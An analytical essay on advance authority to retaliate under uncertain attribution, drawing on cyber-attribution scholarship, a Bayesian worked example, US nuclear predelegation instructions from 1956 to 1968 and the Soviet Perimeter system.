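# Standing Authority to Strike Back When the Attacker Is Uncertain

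## What is decided in advance, and where the attacker's identity matters

Standing authority is a government's advance permission to respond to an attack, valid until the government withdraws it. A president may tell a general when to fire without first calling the capital. A ship's captain may set a gun to fire at incoming missiles automatically. Governments make such arrangements because they fear an attack would leave no time for a decision, or no leader alive to make one.

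A government that grants permission to strike back in advance has not seen the attack and may not know who will launch it. It must therefore either name the enemy before there is any evidence or trust somebody else to identify the enemy later from evidence that may be wrong. Judging who carried out an attack, or who is responsible for it, is usually called attribution. Officers with nuclear weapons, border troops and defenders of computer networks all face this problem, as, increasingly, does the software that acts on their behalf. How much of this authority a machine can safely hold depends on which parts of the decision remain open when the attack comes.

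### Four judgements

A response depends on whether an attack happened, who carried it out, what response the rules permit, and who may order it.

Whether an incident was malicious, who was responsible and how to respond are separate questions. A computer that loses files may have an intruder in it or only a flaw in its program, and Lin notes in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that investigators can often infer malice without knowing who was responsible. Knowing the culprit does not settle the response either. After Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrian government did not accuse Israel. Edwards (2017) uses this case to show that victims sometimes know the perpetrator but decline to assign blame because retaliation could escalate the conflict.

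A government can settle each question beforehand or leave it for the day.

| Judgement | If the government settles it beforehand | If the government leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Did an attack happen? | A list of conditions counts as an attack, such as a number of detections or the loss of contact with the capital | Somebody weighs the signs as they come in |
| Who did it? | A rule or declaration names the responsible party without evidence from the particular attack (presumed attribution) | Investigators infer it from the evidence |
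| What response? | Orders fix the weapons and the targets | Leaders choose, and may choose to do nothing |
| Who may order it? | A commander or a machine already has permission | The order must come from the leader |

The rows can be combined freely. For example, a commander may have permission to shoot back immediately, but only once he has judged for himself who fired. A cabinet may announce that it will hold a neighbouring state responsible for anything a certain armed group does, while reserving every decision about the response for itself.

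Both judgements of fact, that an attack happened and who carried it out, also need an evidence threshold, which is how sure the responder must be before acting. Banks, in *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, describes attribution as a matter of degrees of certainty, and Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, likewise object to the common habit of treating it as a problem that one either can or cannot solve. How high the threshold should be depends on the response and its target. Lin observes that policymakers usually want more confidence before they bomb something than before they send a diplomatic protest, and more before they act against a powerful country than against a weak or isolated one. A leader who orders the response at the time can adjust the threshold to the circumstances, but with standing authority somebody has to set it in advance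 or leave the choice to the responder.

### Predelegation, automatic response and declared threats

Predelegation gives a subordinate commander standing authority to act where a leader's order would otherwise be needed. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, compare its use for nuclear weapons with its possible use in computer networks. In their account, the commander gets practical control under stated conditions while elected leaders keep the legal authority. Leaders can make the conditions as tight or loose as they like, and in principle can take back control once contact is restored. A person still has to judge whether the event fits the instructions, and may decide that it does not.

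A commander could abuse that discretion. The arrangement is meant for when nobody can reach the leader, so it cannot depend on a code that only the leader holds. The commander must have everything a valid order requires, and so, as Feaver and Geers point out, could make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 means nuclear command, control and communications) describes the underlying choice for nuclear forces. Under assertive command, weapons stay unusable unless the centre releases them. Under delegative command, the people who hold the weapons can still fire them if the leadership is dead or out of contact.

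An automatic response follows once set conditions are met, with no further human decision. Feaver and Geers think that computer networks may push governments to adopt such responses, because the damage is often complete before a commander can collect evidence. An automatic response removes the person who might notice that the alarm started five minutes after a software update. A machine can check for that too, but only if its designers thought of it or gave it some general ability to recognise odd circumstances. In practice, automatic response can differ little from leaving the decision to an officer, because an officer with ninety seconds and a checklist has little more discretion than a program.

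In a declared threat, by contrast, a leader announces how a certain kind of attack will be answered but gives no subordinate permission to act. The leader may still back down after an attack, and adversaries know this. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a founding work on deterrence theory, mentions the suggestion that a threat becomes more credible if the people with the strongest resolve hold both the means of retaliation and the responsibility for it. Delegation can thus turn a threat that a leader might not carry out into one that somebody else probably will. This deters only adversaries who know about the delegation, but Feaver and Geers note that an enemy who learns too much about the arrangement can look for a way to defeat it.

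### Why interception can do without a name

Interception means stopping an incoming weapon or intrusion, while retaliation means harming the party held responsible. A scenario from Lin shows how much their requirements differ.

Tony administers a Defense Department computer in San Francisco, and an intruder begins to delete its files. The commands come from a computer in Arkansas owned by Karen, who is 84 and not involved. George, who is in Greece, has taken control of her computer. He is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian criminal group. At a recent dinner, a friend in the FSB, the Russian security service, complained to the group's leader about some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco.

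To save his files, Tony needs only the network address of Karen's computer, so that he can cut it off. A prosecutor needs to identify George. A government that wants to deter the next attack by punishing this one has to decide whether the responsible party is Russia, China, Greece, the gang or George alone. Lin argues that technical evidence cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what one means by "responsible". As attribution gets harder, the decision moves to more senior people. Tony can block a connection himself, somebody above him will decide whether to prosecute, and the decision to punish a state belongs at a higher level still.

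Blocking the wrong machine also does less harm than retaliating against the wrong target. In *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau describe an attacker who overwhelms a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked machines. The defender only has to block enough of them to make the traffic manageable. If the defender blocks an innocent machine for a few minutes, its user cannot reach the site for that time, which might have happened anyway because of the attack. For retaliation, Clark and Landau require full certainty about who the attackers are. That is more than any responder can expect to have, and Lin's sliding threshold is more workable, but under either standard retaliation requires more certainty than blocking.

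Automated interception still requires a judgement that something hostile is approaching, and if it is an aircraft, an error kills the people on board. Stopping an attack can also mean reaching outside one's own network. If Tony disables Karen's computer instead of just blocking its traffic, he harms a bystander, even though he has identified the right machine. International law makes a related distinction between countermeasures, which are non-forcible and otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to another state's wrongful act, and pleas of necessity, which require a grave and imminent peril but do not depend on the target state being at fault.

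### Three ways to be wrong

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three mistakes in detecting and attributing attacks. A false alarm is a signal of an attack when there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to imitate a Russian intrusion. A missed attack is a real one that the victim fails to detect. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking Iranian centrifuges, the operators blamed faulty parts, incompetence or internal sabotage. Misidentification means blaming the wrong party for a real attack. In 1998 American investigators at first attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to originate.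 The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

A defender who only intercepts attacks risks false alarms and missed attacks. Retaliation adds the risk of misidentifying the attacker, which an adversary can cause deliberately with a false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's.

Better equipment can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but at a given level of spending, reducing one increases the other. Schelling describes a warning system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. If its operators lower the threshold of evidence for reacting, they miss fewer planes but are more likely to start a war over a seagull. Schelling also showed how two frightened opponents with such systems might make each other more dangerous. When the danger of a surprise attack grows, each side lowers its threshold, which makes it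 more likely to attack by accident and gives the other side a reason to lower its threshold too. The risk of war can therefore rise even if neither side wants one. A threshold fixed years earlier would not drift this way during a crisis, though it might have been wrong from the start.

### A worked example

Suppose a country knows it has been attacked and has three suspects. Before looking at the evidence, analysts put the chance that A did it at 60 percent, B at 30 and C at 10. They then find a piece of code that appears in 80 percent of A's attacks, 40 percent of B's and 40 percent of C's.

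Imagine 1,000 attacks with this mix of culprits. A carries out 600 of them and leaves the clue in 480. B carries out 300 and leaves it in 120. C carries out 100 and leaves it in 40. The clue therefore appears 640 times, and 480 of those attacks are A's. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in probabilities:

P(A given the clue) = (0.60 × 0.80) / (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.40) = 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75

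Whether a 75 percent chance that A is responsible justifies a strike depends on the stakes. If hitting the wrong party does three times as much harm as hitting the right one does good, 75 percent is exactly the break-even point. A standing rule also applies more than once. If the rule is to strike A whenever the clue appears, and the clue appears in four independent incidents, the chance that all four strikes fall on the right party is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 32 percent. That leaves a 68 percent chance that the country attacks A at least once for something A did not do.

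The 75 percent can also change after the rule is in place. Baliga and colleagues stress that blame depends on prior suspicion as well as on the technical signal. If A becomes less aggressive, so that analysts would give it only a 20 percent chance of being the attacker before seeing the clue, the same clue raises that chance to only one third. The rule is then wrong more often than right, although the forensic evidence is the same. If the original suspicions still hold but B learns about the clue and plants it in 80 percent of its own attacks, the probability that A is responsible falls from 75 to 63 percent. B has good reason to try this if it knows that the clue will bring a strike on A. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, the likeliest targets for such mimicry are aggressive states and those whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute.

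Waiting can help. If a second, independent clue turns up with the same frequencies as the first, the probability that A did it rises to about 86 percent.

### The case for deciding early, and the case against

Supporters of standing authority make three arguments. First, some attacks finish before anyone can meet to decide on a response. Second, an enemy may kill the leadership or cut its communications, and predelegation would still allow a response. Feaver and Geers call predelegation essentially free compared with the cost of communications that could withstand anything. Third, an adversary who knows that retaliation will come regardless has less reason to strike.

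However, the people who write a rule in advance do not know what will be unusual about the event. Feaver and Geers write of scenarios that planners "can only dimly" imagine. Narrow conditions may fail to cover the attack that comes, while broad ones give the subordinate latitude that few leaders would want to grant over nuclear weapons. Either way, the rule takes effect when the evidence is weakest. Lin concludes that the difficulty with cyber incidents is attributing them both promptly and confidently, since combining forensic traces with intelligence from other sources can take weeks or months.

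The need for speed is an excellent reason to let a subordinate or a machine intercept an attack, but a weaker reason to let them retaliate, because punishment can usually wait if the leaders and their forces survive. Lin finds it plausible that a long delay would change a response's deterrent effect, but says this is not at all clear. Feaver and Geers add that an aggressive cyber counterattack takes so much human planning that authority granted beforehand might save little time. Deterrence gives only qualified support for advance authority to retaliate. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender gains by committing in advance, but should sometimes commit to retaliate less, particularly where attribution is most ambiguous. The case for letting a subordinate or a machine retaliate is therefore strongest when the government expects that nobody will be left to give the order, although there may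 then also be nobody left to check who attacked.

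## United States nuclear instructions, 1956 to 1968: the enemy named beforehand

In the 1950s American officials feared that a Soviet attack would kill the president or cut him off from the forces meant to respond. Dwight Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders written permission to use nuclear weapons without him, and his successors John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson left that permission in force. Most of it was secret, and historians know the details mainly because the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, spent years appealing for the documents, which the government released with many passages deleted.

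The starting point was the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* of March 1956. Under this policy, only the president could authorise the use of nuclear weapons or decide whether to authorise it in advance.

### Nuclear rockets against bombers

Eisenhower first authorised the use of nuclear weapons in advance on 18 April 1956, for air defence. A year earlier, a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had advised him that bombers would arrive too soon after detection for anyone to get his permission. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), which presents research by the historian Christopher Bright, planners wanted nuclear warheads because anti-aircraft weapons were inaccurate and a large blast could make up for a near miss. The panel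 thought the risk to people on the ground was small, since the total explosive power would be about that of one strategic bomb even if the defenders fired everything they had.

This authority was for intercepting aircraft. General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences, told a magazine in 1957 that he could use any weapon he had, without asking anybody, "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". He had to judge that the aircraft was hostile but did not need to know who had sent it. Bright suggests that air defence nuclear weapons may have been among the most dangerous of the period, because they were widely deployed (up to a fifth of the American arsenal in 1961) and officers could fire them in a crisis without a presidential order.

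During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, narrowed the authority. The war plan for Florida allowed only conventional anti-aircraft weapons. General John Gerhart, by then in charge of air defence, asked whether he could still use nuclear ones if bombers came from Cuba. The Chiefs told him to stay non-nuclear unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. This in effect required more evidence, because a few aircraft from Cuba might be a local raid, while simultaneous attacks in several places would mean a general war. The missiles that the Army sent to Florida carried conventional warheads, so units there could follow the order. Most batteries of the same missile elsewhere in the country had few or no conventional warheads, and their officers would have had little to fire except nuclear weapons.

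### The instructions of 1957 to 1960

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. James Lay summarised it the following year in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, addressed to Gordon Gray, the president's national security assistant. Besides meeting air attacks, it would also let commanders use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States by sea, in defence of American forces abroad, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It did not take effect until late 1959, after the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them.

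The recipients included the heads of the European and Atlantic commands and of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. The 1957 text let the authority pass down to commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. But Eisenhower insisted that a subordinate such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe should receive it only with specific presidential approval, according to documents later released by the National Security Archive.

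Practice may have been looser. In The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), Daniel Ellsberg, who had questioned commanders in the field for the government, described a major at Kunsan in South Korea. In 1960 the major had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt he could send them to their targets in Russia and China. This is one visitor's recollection, 17 years later, of what one officer believed. Still, an officer who has the weapons and misunderstands his orders is dangerous, however carefully the orders are worded.

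Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes the master text, which officials revised between 28 January 1959 and 12 May 1960. To keep commanders from answering a skirmish with nuclear weapons, it listed the kinds of attack that counted:

- a submarine launching missiles against the United States;
- an attack on a major American force by missiles, bombers or other aircraft;
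- a major assault on an area abroad that major American forces occupied;
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

Apart from the word "missiles", the overseas provisions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attack. If Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have replied with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it fitted the plans of the United States and its NATO allies, who expected to use nuclear weapons early in any large war in central Europe.

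Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964, on the understanding that it was basically the same as Eisenhower's. McGeorge Bundy (1964), in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, reduced it to four situations.

| Situation | What the commander could attack | Duty to reach the president first |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through |
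| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | The Soviet Union | Every effort |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort consistent with preserving the command |

Bundy attributed the difference in freedom to Eisenhower's view that the decision was much less serious when the weapons would hit only military forces. Commanders therefore had the most freedom to stop an attack, and retaliation was the most restricted. The fourth situation falls between these. A general under assault in Germany could see the forces attacking him and had permission to strike them, so mistaking which government had sent them would not by itself have led to the bombing of Moscow.

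### Accident and misinformation

Eisenhower followed the drafts closely. In June 1958 he objected that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed could require more delegation. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the instructions would leak and that allies might then restrict American weapons or expel American forces. In response, Eisenhower let only six or seven commanders read them. In November 1959, according to Burr, he was still tightening phrases that might give the Pentagon "license", and he wanted the deputy secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the text the same way.

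Eisenhower was especially worried about small incidents. At a meeting on 19 December 1958, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked whether a commander would suddenly decide to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his fleet if a submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He also mentioned the USS *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937 without starting a war. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that the document set out only principles, and that each commander would get separate instructions for such cases. Eisenhower let the subject pass but kept the document for further study.

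A commander who cannot reach the president has to decide whether two torpedoes are a "major assault", while a president who hears of them can wait a day to see whether more follow. During the Taiwan crisis of 1958, when Eisenhower could make the decision himself, he ordered that the first response to any Chinese military action be conventional.

The final instructions put several checks on the commander. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the permission applied only "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers later borrowed that phrase for their title. The commander had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lapsed as soon as he could communicate with the president or a successor. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on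 the United States, he had to confirm, by procedures that the president had approved, that the attack had occurred.

The Atlantic commander's version of the instructions, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, contains part of a test for whether an attack had occurred. He was to identify every possible means of communication in advance, and to use all available means to find out whether there had been an attack. He could assume there had been one only after establishing that communications were impossible. He also had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, which left some time to correct an error after launch.

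The test protected him against acting on a rumour, but it made silence count as evidence. If every channel failed for some other reason, he could follow the procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion. How likely that was depends on how many independent channels he had, and the deleted passages may have required other evidence as well. He also could not tell from a dead line who had attacked.

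Censors have withheld much of the rest. Pages 4 to 6 of the Strategic Air Command memorandum and pages 4 to 8 of the Atlantic one are missing, and only short fragments of the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* are available. Burr reported in 2001 that the list of people allowed to know of the instructions was also still classified.

### "Sino-Soviet" attackers

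The 1957 authorisation allowed commanders to defend American forces abroad against "Sino-Soviet Bloc attacking forces", and later texts kept the phrase. The phrase grouped two governments as one enemy before there was any attack to investigate.

An August 1958 draft went further by letting the commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft that joined in an attack belonged to the Sino-Soviet bloc. Lay objected that in a Middle Eastern war it might belong to a country in the region. Whether the final text kept this provision is not public. Gray took the draft to Eisenhower that September, according to his *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*. By December the drafters had narrowed other provisions that had let commanders attack any element of Sino-Soviet forces without restriction.

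Those revisions restricted retaliation against the Soviet Union more than against China. Eisenhower noticed in December that the new limit on retaliation mentioned only the Soviet Union, and asked about China. Quarles told him that it did not rule out an attack on China. Commanders could pursue an attacker into any territory necessary except the Soviet Union, and could enter that too after an attack on the United States. Eisenhower thought that American forces might hit Chinese bases that threatened them, but should not hit Chungking, a large inland city, "with big weapons". Gray assured him that retaliation would be limited to removing the local threat.

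If the United States itself came under nuclear attack, the 1959 instructions permitted retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible". That wording leaves open who the attacker is, which counts against reading the whole document as presuming Soviet guilt. The drafters expected the president to have about the same information as the Defense Department on which nation had attacked. A commander on his own had a procedure for confirming that an attack had happened, but the released pages contain no comparable procedure for identifying the attacker.

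In 1959 this gap may have looked small. Apart from the United States, only the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union was the only plausible attacker if a nuclear weapon struck an American city. France tested its first bomb in February 1960 and China in October 1964. By then China and the Soviet Union had also quarrelled openly, so an attack by one was no longer good evidence that the other was involved. The presumption was reasonable when officials adopted it, but became less so while the document remained in force.

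### Furtherance

By March 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, uses notes of a White House meeting on 14 October 1968 to work out what they required. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever of them had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. The Soviet Union later built its Perimeter system for the same kind of emergency, the loss of its leadership during an attack.

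Burr calls the response nearly automatic. A commander still had to order it, so it was predelegation, but he had little left to decide.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier documents. The 1959 instructions referred to the enemy identified as responsible, and Bundy's 1964 summary named the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation without mentioning China. The most likely explanation is the war plans that commanders would have carried out. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, which the military drew up in 1960 to coordinate all American nuclear strikes, provided for one massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. A commander could correctly identify the Soviet Union as the attacker and still destroy China. Burr cites an estimate that the attack would have killed 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. General David Shoup, the head of the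 Marine Corps, objected that it was "unfair" to attack China if China had done nothing to provoke it.

A revised plan soon let the president spare particular countries by ordering a "withhold". Burr infers that Furtherance contained no explicit instruction for commanders to spare China when the president was missing. He cannot confirm this because the released copy of the 1964 text is almost entirely blacked out, but the 1968 notes show that Johnson's advisers believed the problem was real.

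Clark Clifford, the secretary of defense, recommended changes in September 1968. Johnson's civilian and military advisers supported them unanimously at the October meeting, and Johnson approved them the next day. Commanders could now make a limited response aimed at the country that had attacked, which mattered most if the attack was small or accidental. They also had to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said the old rule "was dangerous."

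He had good reason. If a Soviet missile launched by accident had killed Johnson in 1967, a commander who obeyed his orders would have turned the accident into a general nuclear war and attacked a country that had no part in it. By then the Soviet Union could have replied in kind, whereas in the 1950s the United States still had a large superiority. Robert McNamara, Clifford's predecessor, had seen part of the problem. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he worried in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide to launch. Fourteen months later he nevertheless recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

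The new orders required someone to identify the attacker, but the available papers do not show how a commander without a president would have done it. They also do not define a "limited" response. The date the orders took effect is censored, and Burr found no record of whether Richard Nixon kept them when he became president three months after the meeting.

### Kennedy's declaration on Cuba

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He said the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would retaliate fully against the Soviet Union.

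Kennedy's declaration is a clear case of presumed attribution, since the only fact left to establish was where the missile had come from. Radar can help with that, but it cannot show who gave the order. Under the declaration, Moscow would have been answerable even if a Soviet officer had fired without permission or Cuban soldiers had seized a launcher. Soviet leaders also could not hope to launch from Cuba and blame Fidel Castro.

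Kennedy's declared threat gave no commander permission to fire and left the president free to hold back. But Eisenhower's instructions were still in force. Kennedy had known about them since the day before his inauguration, when General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the book of existing "advance authorizations" (Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). Bundy warned him the same month that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative, but Kennedy left the instructions unchanged.

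Kennedy's presumption is easier to defend than the one in Furtherance, because blaming a party in advance can make an attack less likely if that party can prevent the attack and knows it will be blamed. The missiles in Cuba were Soviet, and the Soviet government could guard them, lock up the warheads or take them home. Kennedy's threat was public, so the Soviet government had a reason to do so. In 1967 China had no control over Soviet missiles and did not know that an American commander might hold it responsible for them, so nothing it did could have kept it off the target list.

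Secrecy weakened the argument that the instructions as a whole deterred attack. Partridge's interview had made the air-defence authority public, but the broader arrangements became public only in the early 1980s. During the 1964 election campaign, after his opponent Barry Goldwater raised the subject, Johnson said in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him privately that this was inaccurate and that he should acknowledge instructions for special contingencies. Johnson never corrected the statement. Soviet planners may have guessed that some such authority existed, but Johnson had publicly said otherwise.

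### The president's legal power to delegate

The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975) that the president alone has the basic authority to order nuclear use, and can delegate it to officers in the chain of command "virtually without limitation".

The argument starts from the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. Presidents have always let military officers choose tactics and weapons in war, and the researchers found nothing in the Constitution or in statute that treats nuclear weapons differently. They then considered two laws that might get in the way:

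- Section 301 of title 3 of the United States Code lets the president delegate functions to officials whose appointment requires the Senate's consent, but the delegation must be in writing and published in the *Federal Register*. Nobody would publish secret nuclear orders there. The researchers answered that a commander in chief's power to delegate is separate from this statute, and that Congress probably cannot attach such conditions to it.
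- The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the president order the delivery of weapons to the Defense Department for such use "as he deems necessary". They did not think that the word "he" prevented him from letting somebody else decide.

The legislative researchers also thought advance delegation might be prudent if a surprise attack could disable the president while his successor was out of reach. No court had tested their opinion, and the lawsuits they found over the Atomic Energy Act concerned nuclear testing. They did not address the more disputed question of when a president may start a war without Congress, which bears on any permission to answer a conventional attack abroad with nuclear weapons.

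Even the order of succession was unclear in practice. According to notes of Johnson's meeting with the Joint Chiefs in March 1964, the power would pass from the president to the vice president and then to McNamara. But the United States had no vice president at the time, and by law the speaker of the House was next in line. Commanders were supposed to exhaust every effort to reach the president or his successor, but the officials who briefed them named a different successor from the one in the statute.

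### Assessments of the risk, and what is known now

In *Ike's Hair Trigger* (1998), a study of Eisenhower's decisions, Peter Roman asked why civilian leaders willingly gave up control over something so important and accepted greater danger. Burr answers that Eisenhower thought the risk tolerable because he trusted his commanders and did not believe Soviet leaders would choose to destroy themselves. Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), called the underlying conflict "always/never" because leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off without it. Predelegation makes the first more likely but the second somewhat less so. Bruce Blair, in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), was more concerned with forces ready to launch within minutes on the basis of a warning, a posture that had developed alongside predelegation.

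Feaver's conflict is usually illustrated with an officer who exceeds his authority, but the fault that Johnson corrected in 1968 was in the instructions themselves. An officer could have attacked the wrong country by obeying them. Only a handful of people could read the instructions, which probably made such faults harder to find, since few could object. Three presidents approved the rule against China, and it remained in place even though Eisenhower directly asked about China's status at least once.

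Blair's research indicates that some form of predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that elements of it still existed. The White House declined to comment. In 2001 the Defense Department apparently opposed the full release of Eisenhower's instructions because parts of them related to war plans then in effect. This suggests that predelegation may have continued, though the overlap might have concerned targets or procedures instead.

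Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record still did not show whether predelegation had survived. The Defense Department told Congress's researchers in 1975 that only the president could authorise nuclear use, but Johnson had said much the same in 1964, while the Furtherance predelegation instructions were in force, so such statements do not settle the question. Plans to keep the government functioning after an attack may have replaced predelegation. If so, the effort goes into ensuring that a lawful successor is alive, in contact and able to ask who launched the missiles before ordering a reply.

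## Retaliation after the leadership is lost: the Soviet Perimeter system and North Korea's law

Like Eisenhower, Soviet planners worried that an attack could kill their country's leaders before they could order a reply. They built a communications system called Perimeter, better known in the West as the Dead Hand, to carry a launch order after such an attack. North Korea addressed the same problem in a 2022 law. Both arrangements probably still require human action to launch, though popular accounts describe them as machines that fire on their own.

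### From alarm to launch order

In the second half of the 1960s, rival Soviet missile designers disagreed so sharply about nuclear strategy that the government set up a commission to settle the matter. It recommended a force that could survive an attack and then retaliate. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, planners also considered but rejected launch on warning, which means firing after radars or satellites report incoming missiles but before any warhead explodes. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so the Soviet Union did not need to launch before they arrived. Soviet radars also stood on Soviet territory, so they would have detected an attack too late to leave much time for a decision.

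Podvig reconstructs the resulting procedure largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories:

1. Satellites or radars detect a launch. The warning system classifies it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch, and the alarm goes to the General Staff, the central command of the armed forces.
2. The duty officer sets up a conference call, probably with the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
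3. If they agree, they send a preliminary command. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot execute a launch order, and this command makes it able to. It does not launch anything, so the leaders could send it on fairly weak evidence.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders, if they are alive, decide whether to retaliate. They could decline, for instance if a single missile looked like an accident.
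6. If the leaders are gone, a reserve command post may give the order. The preliminary command has already authorised it to do so, on condition that it confirms the explosions and establishes the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
7. Perimeter's command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, send the order directly to the silos and bypass every headquarters in between.

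The reserve post received its authority only when the leaders sent the preliminary command, presumably in a crisis, whereas Eisenhower's commanders held theirs for years at a time. A cut cable on an ordinary day therefore could not have led to a launch. The designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact.

Requiring several conditions at once can make an error very rare, but only if the conditions fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any year there is a 1 in 10 chance of a false alarm serious enough to produce a preliminary command. While that command is in force, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors wrongly report a nuclear explosion, and a 1 in 100 chance that all contact with Moscow fails. If these are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million per year. But an exploding ammunition depot might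 both shake the sensors and cut the cables. If such events cause a tenth of the false explosion reports, the chance rises about elevenfold.

An accidental explosion of a real warhead near Moscow would be worse, because the sensors would correctly detect a nuclear explosion and the leaders might be dead, even though there had been no attack.

### How much of it was automatic

Bruce Blair, an American specialist in accidental launch, did much to create the image of a machine that decides for itself. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a Soviet exercise of 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles, along with permission to act independently. The station then sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site, which relayed it in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan. That missile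 left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

Blair wrote that in a real war, electronic devices at the station would register nearby nuclear explosions and a break in contact with the General Staff, and would then form the launch order themselves. The missiles would fire without any action by their crews. The exercise is good evidence that the order could travel the whole way, but weaker evidence about who would have decided to send it. Blair mentioned a small team at the station who carried out mechanical procedures, but not whether they could refuse. He later used the term "semi-automatic" in a passage that appears in Walter Jon Williams' blog post *doomsday now* (2009).

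The best-known version comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped to build Perimeter. Thompson (2009) interviewed him for the magazine *Wired* and set out four if/then conditions, which Gizmodo reproduced:

- If a senior official has switched the system on, it checks seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil.
- If there are such signs, it checks whether any communication links to the General Staff still work.
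- If they do, and between about 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that somebody who can order a counterattack is still alive.
- If the links are dead, it passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

People often leave out the last condition when they retell the story. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, authority then returned to human officers stationed underground.

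Podvig describes in more detail the fully automatic version, in which the reserve post would send the order as soon as all the conditions held, perhaps with nobody involved. According to Soviet documents, officials discussed this in the 1980s. One idea was to activate it during a "threatening period" and tell the adversary. Too few leaders supported it, and the same documents show that the system never operated in this mode. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

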